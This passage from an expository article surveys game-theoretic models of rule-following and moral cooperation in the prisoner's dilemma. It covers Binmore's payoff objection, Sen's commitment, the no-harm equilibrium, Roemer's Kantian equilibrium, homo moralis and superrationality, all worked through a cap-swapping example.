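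Rules can also conflict. Suppose Bill has promised Rose his cap and has promised his brother that he will bring the same cap home. Both actions now get a 0, so they tie again, and again payoff decides. Bill keeps the cap because he prefers having two caps to having one. He acts exactly as he would if he had made neither promise, which can't be right.

*Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) gives a logic for such cases. An agent faces a dilemma between several statements if she must consciously choose which of them will be true. In one example, every available action kills either Alice or Bob. If an action that kills neither is added, the dilemma disappears, even though the two deadly actions are still available. The method assigns a cost to each sacrifice. For people who hold that some actions are wrong whatever their results, those actions have infinite cost.

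An infinite penalty for breaking a rule resembles a lexicographic ranking while a permitted action is available, since nobody would accept the penalty to get a payoff of 4. The two differ when every action is forbidden, because four minus infinity is no better than three minus infinity and Bill can't use his payoffs to choose. A modeller who wants an answer has to rank the rules themselves, perhaps putting the earlier promise first, or count breaches and have Bill commit as few as possible. Putting rules first doesn't by itself settle which method to use.

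### The objection that the game has changed

The economist Ken Binmore has objected for decades that anyone who models a cooperator this way has written down the wrong game. He has little patience with universal rules in general. In *Why all the fuss?* (Binmore 2015), he recalls that when his mother asked what would happen if everybody behaved like that, he thought, "I am not everybody; I am just me." He thinks Kant was wrong for the same reason she was.

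Binmore's technical argument concerns where payoffs come from. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes and criticises it at length. Binmore first asks what a player would do if he knew that the other had cooperated. If the player would defect, the modeller assigns a higher payoff to defecting against a cooperator than to mutual cooperation. Binmore then asks what the player would do if he knew that the other had defected. The payoffs only record the answers, so Binmore calls it "nonsense" to suggest that anyone defects because the payoff is higher.

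Bill the rule follower would answer these questions by saying that he would hand over his cap in both cases. The modeller therefore writes larger numbers for cooperating, which produces the table of 4s, 3s, 2s and 1s above. In that table, cooperating is dominant and mutual cooperation is best for both players, so neither faces a dilemma.

Lehtinen rejects the claim that choices define payoffs. Bill chooses between two actions without knowing what Rose will do, and he never chooses between cells of the table. Asking what he would do if he knew her choice is therefore asking about a different game. If such questions were allowed, a modeller could equally ask whether Bill would rather have both caps swapped or neither, which is the question Roemer's cooperator asks himself, and Bill would say both. Lehtinen concludes that none of these imaginary choices should decide how Bill plays the real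 game.

In some games, the choices that would reveal a player's preferences are impossible even in imagination. Lehtinen takes an example from Hausman in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth and she decides whether to accept. Darcy would rather she said yes, but he can't reveal this by choosing yes, because only Elizabeth can choose the answer. Hausman makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, where each player prefers that the other cooperate.

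Another dispute concerns what counts as an outcome. Sen observed that a polite person may decline the last apple in a bowl but take one when there are two. Binmore replies that the modeller has described the outcomes badly, because taking the last apple in front of disapproving company is a different outcome from taking one of two. Lehtinen accepts this, but points out that a modeller can only make the correction if he already knows about etiquette, since he can't infer the explanation from the choices alone. Similarly, someone who sees Bill hand over his cap can't tell whether Bill is kind, principled or confused.

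This defeats the claim that choices define payoffs, but it helps the rule follower less than it might seem to. Lehtinen thinks that defecting is the rational choice in a real prisoner's dilemma, because it has a higher expected payoff however likely Rose is to cooperate. He also agrees that if someone cooperates, the prisoner's dilemma can't have been a complete description of the players' "motivations and constraints". Hausman, who also opposes defining preferences by behaviour, takes payoffs to be total evaluations of the outcomes, in which case they already include Bill's scruples.

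So the objection doesn't depend on revealed preference. It then amounts to a requirement that the modeller put everything that matters to the player into the payoffs before solving the game. Binmore wants Sen's examples of moral motives treated this way too.

### Sen's reply and the case for two rankings

Sen (1977) argued in *Rational Fools* that putting every motive into the payoffs loses something important. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, trace his argument to a distinction between narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. If Bill hands over his cap because Rose's disappointment would spoil his day, he acts from sympathy, and his own welfare rises when hers does. If he hands it over even though he would be better off keeping it, he acts from commitment. Payoffs can easily include sympathy, but they can't include commitment if they are meant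 to show how well off the player is, because commitment means choosing something that leaves him worse off.

Economists often use a single ranking to represent a person's interests, his welfare, his view of what should be done and his actual behaviour. Sen thought that a person with no use for these distinctions must be "a bit of a fool". Binmore can fairly answer that he never meant payoffs to measure welfare, but then he needs a second set of numbers to determine whether anyone gained.

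In Game A, a follower who meets a defector gets his second-best outcome according to the table of 4s, 3s, 2s and 1s, although he has lost a cap and got nothing for it. In the original table, the defector gets his favourite outcome. A modeller who keeps only the table of 4s, 3s, 2s and 1s can predict what a follower will do, but he can't say that Rose took advantage of Bill, or that two followers escaped a trap, because that table contains no trap.

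The players act as if they had the ranking in one table, and they judge the results by the ranking in the other. According to Peacock in *Conclusion*, Sen stressed that people who cooperate by following a moral rule do better by their true preferences. In Game A they get 3 instead of 2, and both numbers come from the payoffs they set aside when they chose.

A person must still decide which ranking to act on. Harsanyi had already proposed that people have both ethical and subjective preferences. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) recounts Sen's objection that this offers no guidance when the two conflict. Sen proposed ranking the rankings themselves, an idea he had begun to develop in 1974 in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*. Bill might judge it best to rank the outcomes of Game A as a rule follower does, next best to rank them as someone who cooperates with cooperators does, and worst to rank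 them by his own payoff.

A ranking of rankings is useful for expressing a moral judgement, but Bill can accept that judgement and still keep his cap, just as a smoker can sincerely wish he preferred not to smoke and still smoke. Lexicographic priority settles the conflict between the rule and the payoffs by having the rule win every time, which is a strong assumption about people. By 1997 Sen was describing a person who first narrows his options to those he considers permissible and then picks the best of them. This is the model with marks of 1 and 0, except that Sen thought of the limits as a person's own constraints on his choices, so he had no need to call them preferences.

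Hargreaves Heap and Ismail's defence is about how the motive responds to payoffs. In the usual models of altruism, one person's enjoyment rises or falls with how much the other receives. If Bill is mildly altruistic, he may keep his cap when swapping would bring Rose 2 but may well hand it over when swapping would bring her 20. The no-harm rule, by contrast, forbids an action that lowers Rose's payoff 1 below the reference point just as strictly as one that lowers it 100 below. Changing the size of the benefit to the other player can therefore distinguish an altruist from a rule follower, much as changing the stakes distinguishes a rule follower from a player with a duty bonus.

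Hargreaves Heap and Ismail also consider whether the law could be built into the game, so that players would not have to apply the rule themselves. A modeller could include only legal actions, but then game theorists could never study why people obey the law, keep contracts or engage in civil disobedience, since players would have no option to break the rule. A modeller could instead subtract the price that courts put on harm from the payoffs. They answer that courts test only a small share of cases, so there is often no price to subtract, and people have to apply the principle for themselves.

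Binmore can still keep his convention. If "payoff" means whatever a player's choices are consistent with, rule followers aren't playing a prisoner's dilemma, so their cooperation doesn't solve one. If it means how well each outcome serves the player apart from the rule, Game A is a prisoner's dilemma, and the rule followers get out of it by not maximising their payoffs. Observing more rounds of the same game can't settle which convention is better, because, as Lehtinen points out about experiments, results that contradict a prediction may mean that the payoffs were wrong, the theory of how people play was wrong, or the players weren't rational.

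A modeller must not use both conventions at once. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail's payoffs include psychological losses, so any guilt Bill would feel about keeping his cap has already been subtracted from his 4. If the result is still more than 3, he is in a prisoner's dilemma, and his reason for putting the rule first must be something other than that guilt.

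## Solving the game under a rule against harming others

Hargreaves Heap and Ismail put the rule that nobody may harm another player ahead of payoffs. The idea grew out of S. M. Amadae's 2016 book *Prisoners of Reason*, in which she argued that game theory had dropped the classical liberal rule against harm. She conjectured that restoring it would greatly change what rational players do in a prisoner's dilemma. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail turned this conjecture into a model and called its solution a no-harm equilibrium. It can lead Bill and Rose to swap caps, though not from every starting point.

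### Harm needs a reference point

In the model, a player suffers harm when his payoff falls, so the modeller has to decide what it falls from.

Philosophers have the same difficulty outside games. Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* compares several baselines. If we compare a person with how he was before, a doctor who slows a patient's decline has harmed him, because the patient still ends up sicker. If we compare him with what would otherwise have happened, a man who chokes someone in a rage does no harm, provided he would have dismembered his victim if he hadn't learned to control his temper. Immerman prefers to ask whether the victim is worse off than if the other person had done nothing to him.

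Hargreaves Heap and Ismail let any outcome in the game be the reference point, as long as the players share it, and work out what follows in general. Bill and Rose arrive wearing their own caps, so mutual defection is the obvious reference point for them.

Another difficulty is that every outcome in Game A results from two choices, so it isn't clear who caused it. To assign outcomes to individuals, Hargreaves Heap and Ismail use the theory of moves, which the political scientist Steven Brams set out in a 1994 book. In this theory, play starts at one of the outcomes in the table, the players take turns changing their own actions, and nobody receives a payoff until the changes stop (Brams and Ismail, 2021, *Every Normal-Form Game Has a Pareto-Optimal Nonmyopic Equilibrium*).

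### Stay, move and pass

In the no-harm version, a player has three options on his turn. He can move, switching his own action and so changing the current outcome. He can stay, which amounts to proposing that the current outcome be final. Or he can pass the turn to the other player.

If both players stay at an outcome, it becomes final. If one stays and the other moves away, play continues, and the outcome where the first player stayed becomes the new reference point. If both pass in succession, the game ends at the reference point, even if they are currently at a different outcome. To prevent cycling, the model limits how often a player can make the same choice at the same outcome, usually to once.

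The rule against harm applies only to decisions to stay at an outcome. Bill may stay at an outcome only if Rose gets at least as much there as at the reference point. He may move through outcomes that are bad for her, because nobody receives those payoffs. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail reason that only a decision to stay can help make an outcome final or change the reference point.

The players are also far-sighted. Each works backwards from the end of the sequence and picks the permitted option that will eventually serve him best, knowing that the other does the same.

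### Game A from four starting points

Suppose both players are defecting and Bill has the first turn. He switches to cooperating, which gives him 1 and Rose 4. Rose would prefer to stay there, but the rule forbids it because Bill would have less than the 2 he started with. She could pass, but Bill won't agree to an outcome that gives him 1. Her best option is to cooperate too, which gives each of them 3.

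Bill could now take his cap back to reach 4, but he isn't allowed to stay there either, since Rose would have only 1. She would take hers back, and they would end up with 2 each because the limit on repetition prevents another round. So both stay at 3. These steps depend only on the order of the payoffs, so they also work in Games B and C.

Brams's far-sighted players, who have no rule against harm, stay at 2 each. In the version Brams and Ismail describe, a single player can end the game by declining to switch. If Bill hands over his cap, Rose stops the game and collects 4. Bill foresees this and keeps his cap. To change this outcome, the rule only has to remove Rose's option of stopping at 4.

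The result is less attractive if Bill already has both caps. The reference point is then 4 for him and 1 for Rose. Rose can take her own cap back, but she may not stay at that outcome, because Bill would fall from 4 to 2. Every other outcome also gives Bill less than 4, so she may not stay at any of them, and he doesn't want to. Bill therefore keeps both caps and Rose gets 1, whereas a payoff maximiser in her place could always get at least 2 in the ordinary game by defecting.

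| Starting point | Brams's far-sighted players | Far-sighted players who may not harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Only Rose cooperates | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
| Only Bill cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |

Brams's results for the lopsided starts are open to dispute. When Bill starts with 4 and Rose with 1, Rose's best move is to defect, which gives both players 2. Brams gets 3 each by adding a convention that Bill, foreseeing her move, gives up his 4 first and she lets him. Woerdman (2000), in *Rationality and Stability in the Theory of Moves*, objects that this convention relies on collective rationality and so ignores the conflict that makes the game a dilemma. He finds that Brams's basic rules alone lead to mutual defection from every start except mutual cooperation.

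Hargreaves Heap and Ismail don't need the convention because their players never give up anything for the common good. The lopsided outcomes survive for the same reason.

### Three theorems

Hargreaves Heap and Ismail prove that a no-harm equilibrium exists for every finite game and every reference point, provided the players get roughly equal numbers of turns. They also prove that if no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, the reference point, order of turns and limit on repetition together determine a single outcome.

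Their main theorem is that the players reach a Pareto efficient outcome from any reference point, and that every Pareto efficient outcome results from some reference point. In Game A, this rules out only mutual defection.

An efficient outcome stands if play starts there. Suppose the players ended up somewhere else. Someone must have stayed along the way, and he would have done so only if he expected to finish better off than at the start. Under the rule, anyone who did not stay could not finish worse off and so, without ties, must have finished better off. Everyone would then have gained, which is impossible if the starting point was efficient.

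Suppose the players are about to settle on an outcome when another would be better for all of them. The player whose agreement would make it final can refuse and start moving towards the better one. Each player in turn then switches to his part in the better outcome, or passes if he is already playing it. No one settles at an intermediate outcome, so no one breaks the rule. Under the rule, no other player may stop at an outcome that leaves the refuser worse off than the one he turned down, so he has no reason to accept the original outcome.

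Hargreaves Heap and Ismail compare this with the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics. Roughly, competitive markets lead to an efficient result whatever people own at the start, and any efficient result can arise from some initial distribution of property. Market efficiency does not make the initial distribution fair. Similarly, the no-harm equilibrium protects whatever the reference point gives each player, which should worry anyone who wants the model to recommend cooperation.

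### Why the theorem needs both assumptions

The 2021 version of the paper already stressed that neither rationality nor the rule is enough alone, and Hargreaves Heap and Ismail later gave an example for each. With Bill and Rose as the players, their example of far-sightedness without the rule looks like this:

| | Rose plays left | Rose plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Bill plays top | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
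| Bill plays bottom | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |

Play starts at 1 for Bill and 4 for Rose, and Bill moves first. He switches to bottom, which gives him 3 and Rose 2. They stay there, although both would prefer the outcome that gives Bill 4 and Rose 3. Rose could try to reach it by switching to left and hoping that Bill switches to top. But Bill wouldn't, because he knows she would then switch back to right to get 4.

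Adding the rule makes the result efficient, but only because play never leaves the starting outcome. The rule forbids Bill from staying at an outcome that gives Rose less than 4, so he gets 1 instead of 3.

The other example has the rule but not far-sightedness:

| | Rose plays left | Rose plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Bill plays top | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill plays bottom | 1, 0 | 4, 4 |

The players start at 2 each. Rose switches to right, and Bill foolishly stays, which leaves him with 0 and Rose with 3. The rule permits him to stay because he harms only himself, and his reference point drops to 0. Rose then switches back to left, Bill switches to bottom, and Rose stays, which leaves Bill with 1 and Rose with 0. The rule permits this too, because Bill now has more than 0. Bill also stays, and both end up with less than they had at the start, although neither ever harmed the other.

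The efficiency proof also relies on a table of actions, in which players can get from any outcome to any other by changing their actions one at a time. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail construct a game as a tree of moves, without such a table, in which far-sighted players who follow the rule settle on payoffs of 3 and 2 although 4 and 3 were available.

### Two other games

In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 1. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, but only mutual cooperation is efficient, so players who follow the rule reach it from any starting point.

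In hawk-dove, two hawks get 1 each and two doves get 3 each, while a hawk who meets a dove gets 4 and the dove gets 2. The Nash equilibria are the two outcomes with one hawk and one dove. All three outcomes with at least one dove are efficient, so the rule keeps both equilibria and adds the outcome with two doves. Brams's far-sighted players can reach the same three outcomes without any rule. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore a much better test of what the rule contributes.

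### How much the sequence contributes

The result doesn't depend on the requirement for two players to stay. That requirement might seem to build cooperation into the model, because in a two-player game both must agree, and two people who can settle only by agreement are unlikely to settle on something bad for both. But Hargreaves Heap and Ismail reply that their theorems still hold if any player can end the game alone, as long as the rule against harming others covers that decision too. In larger games, even with the requirement, two players can settle an outcome for everybody.

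The turns matter more, because if only Bill had turns, he could not get from mutual defection to mutual cooperation and would stay at 2. In games with three players, the order of turns can also decide who gains most. In one example that starts at payoffs of 3, 1 and 2, the players end at 8, 8 and 4 if the first player opens, but at 7, 5 and 8 if the third does. Both results are efficient, but the players would have good reason to disagree about who goes first.

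*Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Suzuki and Muto, 2000) studies far-sighted players without a rule against harm, using a different definition of stability. When players can only change their actions individually, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. When they can also change them together, only mutual cooperation is stable, even though either player may later go back on the joint change. For two players stuck at mutual defection, the no-harm rule thus has much the same effect as being able to change actions together.

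Stone (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of Game Theory in International Relations*, called the theory of moves fundamentally flawed and argued that ordinary game theory better fits the cases to which the theory of moves had been applied. Brams (2001), in *Response to Randall Stone*, answered that the critique rested on serious misunderstandings. The dispute affects Hargreaves Heap and Ismail less, because they write out a complete sequential game, though not Game A, and solve it by the standard method of backward reasoning.

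Bill and Rose choose once, without seeing each other's choice. Brams and Ismail suggest that the moves can be mental calculations, so players who seem to choose simultaneously have already played out the sequence in their heads. Suppose Bill has done this and arrived at the outcome of 3 each. He still has his cap in his hand, and the question is what the rule requires him to do with it.

If we measure harm against mutual defection, Bill must hand over his cap when he expects Rose to hand over hers, because keeping it would leave her with 1 instead of 2. If he expects her to keep hers, he can keep his without harming her, since she still gets 2, and he does so because he gets 2 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable when we apply the rule directly to the single choice, just as they are under the maxim "Cooperate only with cooperators". The rule gets Bill out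 of mutual defection only when we apply it to the imagined sequence.

The rule is stricter when mutual cooperation is the reference point. If Bill keeps his cap, Rose gets 1 or 2, which is less than the 3 she gets from mutual cooperation, so he must hand it over whatever she does.

The sequence also depends on what the players know about each other. Bill's opening move makes sense only if he is confident that Rose won't stop at 4. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail assume that the rule and the players' far-sightedness are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. In a real one-shot game, Bill could be wrong about Rose, and he would then get 1.

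### Whether keeping a cap is a harm

In the sequence, Bill falls from 2 to 1 through his own free move, but the rule treats Rose as harming him if she then stays where she is. She could reasonably object that he harmed himself. On Immerman's account she seems to be right, since keeping her own cap is as close as she can get to doing nothing to Bill. If staying isn't a harm, the rule no longer stops her from staying at 4, and the players are back to 2 each.

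In the prison story, by contrast, a suspect defects by confessing, which does something to his accomplice, and cooperates by keeping quiet, which is doing nothing. The two stories have the same order of payoffs, but a rule against harm could plausibly forbid defecting in the prison story and allow it in the other. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail avoid this complication by defining harm only in terms of payoffs, but they also lose the distinction between acting and doing nothing, which many people would make.

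Mill's text doesn't settle the matter. His principle concerns when others may restrict a person's freedom, and *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* distinguishes two readings of it. On one, society may interfere only with conduct that itself causes harm. On the other, it may also interfere with a refusal to help, if interfering prevents harm.

Hargreaves Heap and Ismail expect the rule to fail in practice because people may believe in a freedom without this limit, find the reasoning too demanding, or disagree about what counts as harm or where to measure it from. They conclude that a breakdown of the rule is a reason for the state to intervene, but a prisoner's dilemma by itself isn't. They liken this to the economist Ronald Coase's argument that the case for intervention rests on the cost of making deals, and not merely on one person's actions affecting another.

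Disagreement over the reference point is the most serious of these problems for Game A. The rule protects whatever each player has at that point, so Bill prefers to start from the outcome in which he has both caps, and Rose from the one in which she has both. The model gives neither player a reason to accept the other's choice.

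## Solving the game when each player universalises the choice

Under Roemer's rule, Bill and Rose each ask which action they would most like both of them to take. Each compares only the outcomes in which they act alike, so neither needs a reference point for harm, and their answers don't depend on what they expect the other to do.

Roemer calls the answer a simple Kantian equilibrium. In a game where both players have the same set of strategies, let V(x, y) be what a player gets by playing x when the other plays y. A strategy x* is a simple Kantian equilibrium if, for each player, V(x*, x*) is at least as large as V(x, x) for every other strategy x. In Game A, V is 3 when both cooperate and 2 when both defect, so x* is cooperation.

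Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in a different sense from Nash's, because Bill could still gain by defecting alone. Roemer's player considers only whether he would gain if both players made the same change. From mutual cooperation, the only such change is to mutual defection, which would lower his payoff by 1.

Game A is symmetric, so Bill and Rose compare the same payoffs and reach the same answer without consulting each other. If the players differed, they would typically disagree, and a simple Kantian equilibrium would not exist.

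### Why the result is efficient

Roemer proves that the result is Pareto efficient in two classes of games where a strategy is a number, such as the amount a person contributes to a shared project. In strictly monotone increasing games, a player always gains when the other raises his number, and in strictly monotone decreasing games he always loses.

Suppose Bill and Rose are contributing to a shared project and x* is the best common contribution. Suppose also that some other pair of contributions would make one of them better off and the other no worse off. The two contributions must differ, since no common one beats x*. Say that Rose contributes more, giving y while Bill gives x. She gets at least V(x*, x*) even though Bill gives less than she does. If he raised his contribution to match hers, she would do better still:

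V(y, y) > V(y, x) ≥ V(x*, x*)

But then y would be a better common contribution than x*, which contradicts the assumption that x* is the best. So no such pair exists.

The argument also works in reverse for people who fish on the same lake, where each loses when the others fish more. Roemer (2017), in *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*, gives it for any number of players. Suppose an unequal schedule were better for somebody than the best common schedule, and worse for nobody. The person who fishes least would gain if everyone else cut their hours to hers. Everyone would then be on a common schedule better than the best one, which is impossible.

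This proves only that no other set of fishing hours is better for everyone. Everyone might still do better if the fish were shared differently. For a lake where everyone has the same tastes and keeps what they catch, Roemer finds that no other division of fish and work would improve on the simple Kantian equilibrium.

A Nash equilibrium in which everyone does the same thing is also a common strategy, so it can never be better than the best common strategy. In Game A it is worse, with a payoff of 2 instead of 3.

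### Letting the players choose at random

Cooperating and defecting become the ends of a scale if the players may choose at random. Bill could draw a card from a shuffled pack and keep his cap only if it is a spade, so that he cooperates with probability 0.75. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Roemer's question then becomes which probability p of cooperating Bill would most like both players to use, with each drawing a card separately.

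Both cooperate with probability p², and both defect with probability (1 − p)². Bill cooperates alone with probability p(1 − p), and Rose cooperates alone with the same probability. His expected payoff is therefore:

R p² + (T + S) p(1 − p) + P (1 − p)²

In Game A this comes to 2 + p, which is highest when p is 1, so both hand over their caps for certain.

We can see when this holds in general by starting from full cooperation and letting both players defect with a tiny probability e. Bill and Rose each have a probability of about e of being the only defector, and the chance that both defect is negligible. Bill's expected payoff changes by about e(T + S − 2R), so a little defection raises it if T + S is more than 2R.

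If T + S is at most 2R, the expected payoff is no more than R p² + 2R p(1 − p) + P (1 − p)². The weights p², 2p(1 − p) and (1 − p)² add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of R and P and can't be more than R, the payoff from full cooperation. So universalising leads to full cooperation exactly when T + S is at most 2R.

Games A and B satisfy this condition, since T + S is 5 and 2R is 6. Game C fails it because T + S is 8. The expected payoff in Game C is 1 + 6p − 4p², which reaches its maximum of 3.25 at p = 0.75. Full cooperation would give each player 3.

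When each player draws a card, both hand over their caps about 56 per cent of the time, and both keep them about 6 per cent of the time. In the remaining 38 per cent, one player gets 8 and the other gets nothing. If R, P and S stay as in Games B and C and only the temptation changes, the solution is as follows.

| Temptation T | Probability of cooperating | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (Game B) | 1 | 3 |
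| 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 3.08 |
| 8 (Game C) | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 6.06 |

However large the temptation becomes, the probability stays above one half.

Under Roemer's rule, each player therefore does what they would like both players to do, which means cooperating in only some prisoner's dilemmas. Roemer accepts that Kantian cooperation doesn't always produce what we might intuitively call ideal cooperative behaviour. Harsanyi's rule utilitarians would draw cards too, since the expected total payoff is always twice each player's expected payoff. Writers on the repeated game often add the condition that 2R exceeds T + S to the definition of a prisoner's dilemma, which would exclude Game C.

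A modeller who ranks this rule above payoffs must now assign marks to probabilities instead of actions. In Game C, drawing a card and obeying it gets a 1, while certain cooperation and certain defection both get a 0. This makes the rule much harder to enforce, because if Bill keeps his cap, Rose can't tell whether he drew a spade or cheated.

The result also depends on the size of the payoffs, whereas the argument that defecting is dominant depends only on their order. Suppose the numbers in Game C are pounds and each player values a sum of money at its square root, so that an extra pound matters less to someone who already has several. T + S is then about 2.83 and 2R about 3.46, so both players cooperate fully. A modeller who puts cash amounts into the formula is assuming that the players are indifferent to risk.

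### A weight on the universalised payoff

Roemer's cooperator ignores what Rose will actually do. A payoff maximiser ignores what would happen if she acted as he does. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, combine the two in a type of player they call homo moralis, who attaches a weight k between 0 and 1 to the universalised payoff. If he plays x and the other plays y, his utility is:

(1 − k) V(x, y) + k V(x, x)

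They call k the degree of morality. When k is 0, the player maximises his own payoff, and when k is 1, he is Roemer's cooperator, whom they call homo kantiensis. They reached this formula by asking which preferences evolution would favour.

*Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) interprets the weight as a probability. The player evaluates each strategy as if, with probability k, the other player would also switch to it. The definition does not require him to believe that she will.

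Suppose Bill and Rose play Game A and can't choose at random. If Bill expects Rose to cooperate, handing over his cap is worth 3 to him, since he gets 3 both in the actual outcome and in the imagined one where Rose makes the same choice as he does. Keeping it is worth 4(1 − k) + 2k, or 4 − 2k. If he expects her to defect, handing it over is worth (1 − k) + 3k, or 1 + 2k, and keeping it is worth 2. In both cases, he hands over the cap if k is at least one half.

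Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, give the general condition for cooperating with a cooperator as k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The same reasoning gives k ≥ (P − S)/(R − S) for cooperating with a defector. In Game B these thresholds are one half and one third. If Bill's weight k is 0.4, he therefore hands over his cap when he expects Rose to keep hers, and keeps it when he expects her to hand hers over. He made the same choices in that game when he had a moderate bonus for doing his duty.

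These thresholds assume that players can't randomise. In Game B, if Bill has a weight of 0.6 and is sure that Rose will cooperate, he prefers cooperating to defecting, but he would slightly rather cooperate with probability 5/6. Alger and Weibull (2012), in an extended version of *Homo Moralis*, allow randomising and work out what two players with the same weight do in equilibrium. Applied to the three games, their formula gives these probabilities of cooperating.

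| Weight k | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

In Game A, the probability of cooperation jumps from 0 to 1 when the weight passes one half. In Game B, it rises gradually as the weight increases from one quarter to two thirds. In Game C, it never reaches 1, and at full weight it is 0.75, as under Roemer's rule.

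For some weights, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. This happens when a player loses more by cooperating with a defector than by cooperating with a cooperator. If T, R, P and S are 5, 4, 3 and 1, for example, both are equilibria for weights between one half and two thirds, and the weight alone doesn't determine which one the players reach.

Homo moralis can strictly prefer a random choice between two actions to either action alone, which a payoff maximiser never does. When he imagines both players randomising as he does, his probability p of choosing an action applies to both of them, so his utility contains p². Alger and Weibull note that he doesn't in general satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk.

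### How the weight differs from a strict rule

Someone who puts a rule against defecting ahead of every payoff hands over his cap however large the temptation, but Homo moralis may not. Suppose that T, the payoff for ending up with both caps in Game A, rises from 4 while the other payoffs stay the same, and that the players can't randomise. The weight needed to cooperate with a cooperator is then (T − 3)/(T − 2), which is 0.9 when T is 12. If Bill's weight is 0.9, he therefore defects once T is above 12. He cooperates with a cooperator at every T only if his weight is 1. If he can randomise, even a weight of 1 leads him to draw cards once T is above 5.

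Multiplying every payoff by ten does not change what homo moralis does, because all his thresholds are ratios of payoff differences. The strict rule follower's choice does not change either, but a player with a fixed bonus for doing his duty defects when the stakes are high enough. To tell the three apart, an experimenter therefore needs to vary the temptation separately from the overall stakes.

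Gabriel Istrate proposes another intermediate type in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*. His player abandons the Kantian action only for a payoff more than λ times the payoff from universal Kantian play, where λ is at least 1. The player's degree of greed is 1/(λ − 1), which is zero for a player who never abandons the Kantian action and infinite for a pure payoff maximiser. In Game A, defecting against a cooperator gives Bill 4 instead of 3, so he does it if his degree of greed is above 3.

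Istrate wants this to explain every outcome of a prisoner's dilemma, so that two ungreedy players cooperate, two greedy players defect, and a greedy player exploits an ungreedy one. But his definition doesn't imply that two greedy players both defect. If Bill expects Rose to keep her cap, keeping his own gets him 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so he hands it over however greedy he is. So when two very greedy players meet, one of them ends up with both caps.

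Degrees of greed also change if we add a constant to the payoffs. If we add 10 to every payoff in Game A, a defector gets 14 instead of 13, which is a much smaller proportional gain than 4 instead of 3, so many players who would have defected now cooperate. Adding a constant doesn't change what homo moralis does. Istrate also writes that homo moralis behaves like a payoff maximiser in the prisoner's dilemma unless his weight is 1, but a weight of one half is enough for cooperation in Game A.

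### Three routes to the same mathematics

Before Roemer, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter solved symmetric games this way in a *Scientific American* column, *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983), and called the method superrationality. His argument is about reasoning, not morality. Two good mathematicians who work on the same sum get the same answer, although neither causes the other's. If the prisoner's dilemma has a rational answer, two rational players facing the same problem will both find it and so act alike. They should therefore compare only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for both.

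Critics have called this reasoning magical thinking. In a passage quoted in *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, Hofstadter describes his argument as "simply a statement of faith that reasoning is universal" and says it involves no mystical causality.

In a puzzle from the column, a trillionaire called Platonia writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a prize to anyone who is the only one to reply. Nobody wins if all of them reply or none do, so the only sensible common strategy is a random one. The best is for each to reply with probability 1/20, which gives each about a 1.9 per cent chance of winning and leaves a 62 per cent chance that nobody wins.

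The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed team reasoning for people who ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". Each member works out which combination of actions is best for the team and then does their part in it. In the formal version that Istrate sets out, a function U scores every combination, and the only requirement is that U rises whenever a change makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The highest-scoring combination is therefore always Pareto efficient.

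If U is the total payoff, team reasoning recommends cooperation in Game A, where the total is 6 if both players cooperate and 5 if only one does. In Game C the total is 8 if only one cooperates and 6 if both do, so the team does best if one member hands over a cap and the other keeps both. Bill and Rose still have to settle who hands over the cap. Istrate objects that for any efficient outcome, some choice of U will justify it, including one in which a prisoner sacrifices himself so that his accomplice goes free. He therefore treats Kantian equilibrium as the narrower idea, since it also requires the players to do the same thing.

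Hofstadter's and Roemer's methods give the same numbers in all three games, but they rest on different assumptions about the other player. Hofstadter's argument applies only if Rose reasons as Bill does. If Bill knows that she is an ordinary payoff maximiser, the argument gives him no reason to cooperate, and he keeps his cap. Roemer's definition doesn't mention the other player's reasoning, but he thinks people ask his question when they face a shared problem and have learned to trust each other. He doesn't claim that asking it is rational in a truly one-shot game.

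### Several best answers, or none that is easy to find

The best common strategy in a two-action prisoner's dilemma takes only a short calculation to find, but finding one can be extremely hard in games with many actions. Istrate proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a symmetric two-player game has a common mixed strategy that gives each player at least a given expected payoff. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

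The proof takes a problem known to be hard, finding the size of the largest group of guests at a party who all know one another, and turns it into a game. Suppose Bill and Rose each name one guest, and both get 1 if they name two different people who know each other and 0 otherwise. Their best common strategy is to pick at random from the largest group. If that group has four members, they name different ones three times in four, so the strategy is worth 0.75. Anyone who could always solve such games could therefore always find the size of the largest group. This is a serious objection to the idea that people solve complicated games by universalising, though it doesn't affect Bill and Rose's caps.

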